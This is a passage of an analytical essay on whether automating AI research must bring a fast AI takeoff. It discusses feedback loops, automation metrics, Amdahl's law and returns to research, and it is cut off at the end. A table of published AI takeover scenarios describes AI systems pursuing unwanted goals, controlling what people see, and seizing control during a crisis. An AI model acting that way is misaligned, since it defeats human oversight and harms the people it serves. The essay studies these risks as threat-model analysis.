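# When the degree of AI research automation and the speed of AI takeoff come apart

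## Automated AI research and takeoff speed in accounts of AI takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, pursuing goals that people would not want, make the most consequential decisions about the future. Accounts of how one could happen often include a takeoff, a period when AI goes from roughly human ability to well beyond it. Many also include the claim that progress becomes very fast once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Many experts want to know when AI research will be fully automated because they expect this acceleration, according to *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking the automation from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI.

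The claim raises two separate questions: whether progress must be fast if AI systems do most AI research, and whether AI systems must have done the research if progress is fast. A yes to the first does not imply a yes to the second, because even if automation guarantees speed, people might find a new method that brings the same speed without it.

The terms used for fast AI progress can blur the difference between its speed and its cause. Takeoff speed is the number of years of progress, at the earlier pace, that AI makes in one calendar year, whatever the cause. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration of AI progress that is driven by AI itself and that compresses years of advances into months or less. If human researchers found a method that produced five years of progress in one,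 that would be a fast takeoff but not an intelligence explosion.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any person at all such activities could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) links this passage to "hard takeoff", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for machine intelligence that expands its own powers explosively. Good doesn't separate the degree of automation from the speed of takeoff, because in his account machines do all the designing and an explosion follows. However, he gives no rate for the explosion in this passage and mentions no input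 other than intelligence.

### How developers make a frontier model

Modern AI research requires much besides intelligence. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

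Epoch AI uses a finer division, with six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same six categories to the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone first has to decide whether the idea deserves people's time and a share of the chips. The researcher then chooses which sizes of model to train, what to compare them with, and what result would count as a gain. Next, someone has to write the code, assemble the dataset and often write a new evaluation to score the models. During the runs, someone has to watch for crashes and keep a large cluster of machines working. The results can be hard to interpret,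 since a gain in a small model may not predict a gain in a large one. The researcher reports the findings to colleagues. If the idea keeps improving models at larger scales, a team combines it with other improvements in a core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the next model.

Many descriptions use a simpler division into pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training, which then shapes its behaviour and skills. Epoch AI considered arranging its list this way but decided against it because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in every stage, and others fit none.

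OpenAI says that capabilities advance when all the steps of AI research go right together, and that a failure at any one of them can constrain the whole process. This matters because AI systems do not take on the steps evenly. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they also used them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale a system up. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. A company could therefore automate nearly all the work of building systems and running experiments while people still make most of the decisions.

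### Training, experiment and inference compute

Most of these steps use computing power, or compute. Companies use training compute for the final run that produces a model, experiment compute to decide what that run should contain, and inference compute to run finished models, whether to answer customers or to do research internally.

The final training run is the best known of these costs, but it accounts for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable figures when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.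 The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

Inference is also a large cost. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. In 2024, research had taken the larger share. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

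Companies can move compute between jobs quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI put security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that automates its research could likewise move chips between running AI researchers and running the experiments they propose, but the same chips can't do both at once.

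### The feedback loop

Good's argument, restated for a company that trains models this way, becomes a loop:

1. A developer trains a better model.
2. The developer sets it to work on AI research, where it does tasks that earlier models could not do, or does them faster. The supply of research labour grows.
3. The enlarged workforce finds better software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods.
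4. The developer uses that software to make the next model, and the round begins again.

Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways better software enlarges the research workforce. It can reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies, or reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, so the same chips can produce a more capable one. The extra copies are easy to count as extra researchers, but it is much less clear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption about this "potentially questionable".

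Chan and colleagues also estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Allowing a factor of ten either way, they estimate a workforce of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It also counts only labour, not the compute that so many researchers would want for their experiments.

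Feedback of this kind is not new, since better chips already run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation the current one would do. Developers can also put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. This difference in speed explains the interest in a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, on fixed hardware.

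Several things slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and models need data. Some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time however many researchers are available, such as a long training run, which can last three months or more. So the loop may speed up with each round, keep a steady pace or slow down. The four steps alone don't determine which of these happens, even if AI systems do all the work in the second and third.

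### Clarke and Martin's framework

Accounts of AI takeover vary widely in how much they rely on this loop. In 2021, the researchers Clarke and Martin set out a framework for distinguishing these accounts. The definition of takeover given at the start is essentially theirs. They compared seven prominent scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

Clarke and Martin's first variable is speed. They ask whether there is "a sudden jump in AI capabilities over a very short period", by which they mean much faster progress than one would expect from extrapolating the past. The second variable is whether a single AI system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, which covers what unwanted goals the systems pursue and how they came to have them. A system is outer misaligned if its developers trained it towards the wrong objective, and inner misaligned if it ended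 up with a goal other than the objective they used.

Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo described all but the first of the seven scenarios. Most readers know the first from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. |
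| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | After a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent within months and take over production. |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems that pursue crude targets, such as less reported crime, gradually gain influence at people's expense. |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems trained to make the world look good to people learn to control what people see. |
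| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems that maximise output use up resources that people need to live. |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Systems with unrelated goals behave well until a crisis lets them seize control. |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner | One system invests in improving itself until it can defeat every rival. |

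Speed affects what needs explaining in each of this scheme's scenarios. In a follow-up, Martin, with Clarke's help, observed that a fast scenario needs no explanation of why people failed to correct the AI systems, because they had no time. A slow scenario needs a reason why companies and governments kept deploying dangerous systems for years, and the usual one is strong competitive pressure.

Neither piece lists the share of AI research done by AI systems as a separate factor. Besides the three key variables, Clarke and Martin list six others: how agentic the systems are, how general they are, how strong the competitive pressures are, what makes the takeover irreversible, how alike the systems are, and how they interact. The follow-up adds the crucial decisions that people make, the capabilities a takeover requires, and how far short-term fixes can keep systems aligned.

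Automated AI research appears in some AI takeover scenarios, but it does not consistently correspond to takeoff speed. The "Brain in a box" scenario includes an intelligence explosion, so AI systems drive the progress and takeoff is fast. "Flash economy" is also fast, but it starts from a key breakthrough, and Clarke and Martin do not say in their summary whether people or machines make it. In the soft takeoff scenario, which Clarke and Martin class as slow, an AI system buys hardware and does research to improve itself.

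That last label looks odd because AI progress in the soft takeoff story is much faster than today's. But the progress never jumps, and the speed variable is worded so that "slow" means smooth. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to this usage because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to further AI development all along, while a sudden one would tend to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to the task until near the end. The essay offers this only as a weak expectation, but its case for which takeoff is faster depends partly on who does the research.

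Another definition of takeoff speed is based on automation. A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Because this measure is itself defined by automation, it cannot independently test whether automating AI research makes capabilities grow faster.

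### Four combinations

Anthropic sketches three possible futures, each with more automation and faster progress than the one before. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI systems do much of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. Even then, Anthropic expects the availability of compute, or the speed of finding efficiencies, to determine the pace of progress, so full automation alone does not imply a specific speed.

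Treating automation and takeoff speed separately gives four combinations. In the table, high automation means that AI systems do most of the research work, and a fast takeoff means that AI advances as much in one year as it previously did in several.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | AI systems do most AI research, yet capabilities grow at something like the pace they did when people did it. | AI systems do most AI research, and capabilities grow many times faster than before. |
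| **Low automation** | People do most AI research, and capabilities go on growing at roughly the earlier pace. | People do most AI research, and capabilities surge anyway, through a new method or a sudden increase in computing power. |

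## What degree of automation and takeoff speed each measure

Placing a company or scenario in one of the four combinations requires measuring both quantities. People measure each in several ways, which can give very different results.

Someone who calls AI research "highly automated" may mean that AI systems write most of the code, that they do most of the research tasks, or that they do most of the work with only high-level supervision. The phrase can also refer to uplift, or how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. In its strongest sense, it means AI systems could build their own successor without people. Anthropic's 2026 figures show how much these measures differ at a single company.

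| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of research and development work done with only high-level supervision | 1%, rising to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Uplift, by the staff's median estimate | About 4 times | March 2026 |
| AI able to build its successor alone | Not yet | Mid-2026 |

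The two figures for March measure different aspects of automation. The median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI, in a month when AI did 1% of the work without close direction. Both can be true because a researcher who directs every step can still get far more done when each step takes minutes.

### What each measure of automation counts

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure of automation to count. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also used a broader version of the measure, which includes scripts and experimental code, to put the share at 90% or more. Neither version measures how much of the rest of a researcher's job is automated.

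The degree of automation, f, is the share of research tasks that AI does, with each task weighted by the time a person would need for it. Suppose a project would take a person six hours of coding and four hours of planning and analysis. If AI does all the coding and nothing else, f is 60%. Without the weights, a ten-minute bug fix would count as much as a month-long investigation. But the weights make f hard to measure, because someone has to estimate how long people would take to do work they no longer do.

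The running time of agents is an unreliable measure of how much research is automated. Before June 2026, coding agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That ratio would mean AI was doing about three quarters of the work only if an agent's hour were worth a person's hour. An agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend a day on a dead end, and some researchers run four or more agents at once. Agents also take up people's time. Over the six months to mid-August, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with such figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

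Work done with only high-level supervision is a stricter category, in which people choose the problem and judge the result but don't direct the steps in between. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

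One success of this kind doesn't show how common such work is. Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes regularly measuring how much AI research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues cite it for the rise from 1% to 26%. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that 26% is the share of work in which Anthropic rated Claude the "lead", and that Anthropic rated none of the work fully autonomous.

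Uplift is the vaguest of the measures. Anthropic's figure comes from a poll of 130 employees on its research teams, who compared their output using the model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, points out that "four times" could mean several things:

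- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- The work the company did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

Having four times as many employees is worth much less than having the same employees work four times faster, because some problems can't be divided neatly among more people. Estimating how long last week's work would have taken by hand can also overstate the speedup, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic gained four years of valuable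 work. Anthropic's poll tried to exclude such cases by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess is that AI's help was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast. Anthropic also expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated. In early 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with open-source developers. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models were older and the users less practised, so the trial is weak evidence about the size of today's uplift, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. METR (2026) later reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because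 of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Unlike the other measures, the ability to build a successor is a threshold rather than a share, and it concerns what AI systems could do rather than what they are doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates tests of capability from records of actual use, such as how researchers spend their time. It proposes fourteen metrics because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

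Claude's judgement still falls short of skilled people's. To track it, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and had models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The sample favoured the model, because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

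A company that watches only for the successor threshold could miss a substantial speedup in research before AI automates all of it. METR's review criticised Anthropic's argument because it overlooked this possibility.

### Amdahl's law

Why might an enormous speed-up in most of the work produce only a moderate gain overall? The usual answer is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share p of the original working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

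output multiple = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes eight hours of a ten-hour project instant, two hours remain, so researchers can finish five such projects in the time that one used to take. Automating 80% of the work therefore raises output at most fivefold, however fast the AI is.

| Share of original working time | Output if that share becomes 10 times faster | Output if it becomes instant |
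|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The limit in the right-hand column rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Increasing f from 26% to 50% raises the limit only slightly, while increasing it from 95% to 99% raises the limit from 20 to 100. An error of a few points in measuring f therefore matters little at low levels of automation but makes the measurement nearly useless close to full automation.

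The formula uses a share of working time, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of code. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes 80% of that coding instant, it saves 40% of their working time, and output rises by a factor of about 1.7. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a new bottleneck as Claude has written more code. OpenAI similarly expects the research tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort.

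Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can change the mix. If running an experiment takes almost no human time, they may run twenty variants instead of thinking hard about which two to run. AI may also help people with the remaining 20%, even if it can't replace them. Either change would raise output above the limit in the table.

### Why eight times the code need not mean eight times the research

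Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer can correspond to a much smaller increase in research output, because research also involves other work. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI has helped only with the coding. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, research output is then proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work therefore gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times the research.

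The result depends very little on how easily code can stand in for other work, provided that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value near 0 means that the scarcer input limits output, and a value above 1 means that either input can stand in for the other. The square-root formula assumes that σ is 1. The result is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and about 2.9 when σ is 2.

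Researchers change how they spend their time when coding gets faster. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend fewer hours coding, so producing eight times as much code would require coding to become about 23 times faster. That would leave them far more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more hours coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The gain in research is roughly the same in both cases.

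If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, the eightfold increase in code could not all be useful. Even instant coding would only double the time available for other work, and so would only double the code researchers needed. Either research is more flexible than that, or much of the new code isn't needed.

Lines of code may well overstate how much useful work gets done. AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same functionality. If they write twice as many, eight times the lines is only four times the functionality, and the estimate falls from 2.8 to 2. If half of that functionality adds nothing to research, the estimate falls to 1.4. Redwood Research has suggested that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. Anthropic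 itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

These calculations also leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. I would not put much weight on any exact figure, but a gain of between 1.4 and 3 times is much easier to defend than a gain of 8 times. A gain in researchers' output also doesn't produce an equal gain in AI progress. Redwood Research estimates that even a true fourfold increase in everyone's working speed would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster.

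### Five senses of takeoff speed

"Fast takeoff" is at least as ambiguous as "highly automated". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists more than a dozen usages. The list began with the finding that people who argued about slow and fast takeoff often meant quite different things. Most of the usages relevant here concern one of five things.

Some people use "fast takeoff" to mean a sudden jump. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. If a new model scores as high as the old trend would have reached in ten years, the improvement is a ten-year jump. Clarke and Martin's speed variable is close to this.

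Other writers use "takeoff speed" to mean the time between two milestones. Bostrom measures from when AI is roughly at human level to when it vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Open Philanthropy also measures the time between two milestones, but uses levels of automation as the milestones.

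A third sense is the pace of progress relative to the past, which is takeoff speed as defined at the start. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns speed in this sense. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Pace differs from continuing acceleration, in which each year is faster than the one before. If a company goes from one year of progress per year to three and stays at three, it has had a one-time speed-up. It would be accelerating if it then went from three to nine. The two cases look identical in the first year of the change, but only continuing acceleration could be a software intelligence explosion.

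Finally, some people measure takeoff speed by economic growth instead of by changes in AI itself. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI could make the economy double in months. He is nevertheless on the "slow" side of many debates, because he doubts that one AI project would get far ahead of all the others.

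### The capabilities index and the time horizon

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale for capability, and researchers mostly use two. One is Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored about 154, give or take a few points. The pace of progress on this scale is the number of points the best score rises in a year.

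The time horizon is easier to interpret. METR had people with programming experience complete a set of tasks and recorded how long they took, as Understanding AI explains. It then tests how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2's was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours, which is 5,400 times longer. The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and it is a better guide to what one can delegate without checking.

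Here we measure pace by how long the horizon takes to double. Anthropic says this doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast. By this measure, steady doubling is a constant pace. If we counted added hours instead, even the old trend would have been accelerating all along, so whether progress is speeding up depends partly on the choice of scale.

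The two measures sometimes give different sizes for an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that the time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. It is reassuring that both sped up at roughly the same time, but the two increases imply rather different takeoff speeds.

Estimates can differ widely even on one scale. Anthropic fitted trends to its own version of the index when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that release, reports that the estimated change in pace depended on where Anthropic started the new trend. If the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later start leaves very few models for estimating the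 new trend, so a single strong release has a large effect, and it takes several more releases to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace.

Time horizons are also hard to measure for the most capable models. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. If a takeoff began from there, time horizons would almost immediately become too long to measure with the existing tasks.

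### A trajectory that is both fast and slow

Suppose AI has been gaining 10 points a year on a capabilities index. Over one year, the pace rises smoothly to 30 points a year and then stays there. AI reaches human level at 200 points, just as the pace stops rising, and would vastly exceed all of humanity at 800. Companies release a new model every three months. World output growth rises from 3% to 7% a year.

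This is a fast takeoff by pace, because AI makes three years of progress in every calendar year. It is slow by Bostrom's milestones, since 600 points at 30 points a year take two decades. There is also no large jump, because each model gains 7.5 points on the last one instead of the 2.5 expected from the old trend, and the extra 5 points equal half a year of earlier progress. Progress does not accelerate after the first year. The economy doubles about every ten years, nowhere near every year, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* would classify the case as no takeoff.

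If AI systems also do 95% of the research throughout, two people who agree on every fact about the case will still describe it differently. Someone who judges takeoff speed by the pace of progress will see high automation and fast progress together, as the usual account predicts, while someone who uses Bostrom's milestones will see a clear example of high automation with a slow takeoff.

### Automation before, during and after a takeoff

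The degree of automation also changes during a takeoff, sometimes by a lot. Imagine that AI systems do 20% of AI research when people discover a much better way to train models. Capabilities surge over the following year. As companies put the new models to work, the share of AI research done by AI systems rises to 60% by the middle of that year and to nearly 100% by the end. This counts as a fast takeoff with little automation if we measure automation at the start of the surge, but not if we measure it at the end.

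The degree of automation before the takeoff is relevant to what started it. The degree during the takeoff is relevant to what kept it going, which in this example may well change halfway through the year. The degree afterwards is very little evidence of what caused the takeoff. Once AI systems are much better than people at AI research, companies have every reason to hand the research over to them, so almost any takeoff that goes far enough will end in high automation, whatever caused it.

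Capability scores lag behind research progress, as METR (2026) observed in a July note, because nobody can see the progress until a model is finished. The research behind that model took place months earlier, with the help of older models. To explain a high score in April, one should look at how automated research was in the months before. Similarly, the work that Claude led in August 2026 will show up only in later models.

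Anthropic and Redwood Research have disagreed about what follows from this delay. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that if AI had steepened the trend in capabilities, earlier models were responsible, so the steeper trend would not implicate Mythos Preview itself. Redwood Research thinks this is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. Redwood Research seems right about this, at least as long as other inputs keep up. But its argument is a prediction about the next round of research, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the last one.

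People might do most of the research when a takeoff begins but not a year later, while the same takeoff is still under way. Anyone who says that the degree of automation and takeoff speed diverge therefore needs to say when they are measuring automation, as well as how they define it.

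## Why more automation is expected to bring faster progress

The usual argument that automated research leads to fast progress has five premises. If any one of them is false, progress could stay slow despite heavy automation.

1. AI systems can do the tasks that make up AI research. If people still have to do some of them, those tasks may set the pace, however fast AI does the rest.
2. Using AI for these tasks greatly increases the supply of research labour. It may not if AI researchers cost too much to run in large numbers, or if they learn new skills too slowly to do original work.
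3. Labour is a main input to software progress. If progress comes mostly from running more experiments on more chips, extra thinking adds little.
4. The returns to research do not fall too fast. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a growing workforce will slow down.
5. Nothing else becomes the limit. Once labour is plentiful, progress could still depend on compute for experiments, on data, on how long training takes, or on whether companies and governments choose to go ahead.

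If all five claims are true, software progress gets much faster when AI takes over the research. Fast progress without automation wouldn't contradict any of them.

Companies may well automate AI research before most other kinds of work. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do this research. If the recent trend in time horizons continues, AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a person several months by mid-2028. This extrapolation is tentative, and the hardest research tasks may not follow the trend. In September 2026, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

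The increase in labour depends on what AI researchers cost to run. The estimate of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers assumed costs like today's. Eth and Davidson consider a less favourable case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. The first systems to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect software improvements to lower these costs soon afterwards, so they think high costs would only delay the increase in labour.

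### How much research labour matters

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research) and Eli Lifland, uses a thought experiment to explore how much labour matters. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but differ greatly in how much thinking their employees can do.

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
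|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

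The automated company represents a company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people, so they do fifty years of thinking in one calendar year.

Most people would expect the slow company to do badly, because its staff have only a week to decide how to use an enormous number of chips. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would make at least ten times as much progress. The automated company has a similar advantage over the ordinary one, with fifty times as much time and fifty times as many staff. So it should also make at least ten times as much progress as the ordinary company, and Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times.

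Someone who expects automation to speed up progress only a little therefore has to explain why adding labour would matter so much less than removing it. Beings who thought fifty times more slowly than people might also doubt that faster researchers would help them much, but they would presumably be wrong.

However, there may be a good reason for the difference. Companies can spend money on either staff or chips, and they have an incentive to buy whichever they are shorter of, which would tend to keep the two in balance. Suppose a restaurant has one cook for every oven. If nine in ten cooks leave, it produces far less food, but if it hires ten cooks for every oven, it produces only a little more. If researchers and chips work like this, the slow company would fail and the automated company would be only slightly better than the ordinary one.

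Greenblatt doubts that today's balance between labour and compute is so special. The compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful throughout. Companies also can't get much faster or much better employees by paying more. But researchers had more than a decade to adapt their methods to the added compute, whereas automation might multiply labour within months. Progress may also be limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has grown far less than total compute. I think the thought experiment is a convincing reason to believe that labour matters, but not to expect a twentyfold speed-up, which depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

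### What r means

Even if labour matters a lot, good ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, measure how quickly this happens. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers take a month to double the efficiency of AI software, and that the company gets no new chips. The same chips can now run 2,000 AI researchers. Whether they find the next doubling faster depends on how much harder it is to find:

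- If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much work. The larger workforce needs 1.35 months.
- If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work. There are twice as many researchers, so they again need one month.
- If r is 1.3, the next doubling takes 1.7 times as much work, and they need only 0.85 months.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are also twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

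| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Second doubling | 1.35 months | 1 month | 0.85 months |
| Third doubling | 1.8 months | 1 month | 0.73 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.4 months | 1 month | 0.62 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.3 months | 1 month | 0.53 months |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 9.9 months | 5 months | 3.7 months |

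If r stayed at 1.3, software would improve without limit in less than seven months. This can't happen, because there must be a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall as software approaches it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

When r is 0.7, the loop slows down from the start, yet software still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from software and hardware together. So a loop that is slowing down could still produce a year of rapid progress if it started fast enough.

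### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown, usually measured by the number of researchers.

Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of r of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates elsewhere are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out many of the ways software makes AI more capable rather than just cheaper. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop on fixed hardware, because compute was growing quickly when people made these improvements. That range leaves it quite uncertain whether progress would speed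 up.

More recent estimates are somewhat more favourable to an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

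The true value of r could be higher or lower than these estimates:

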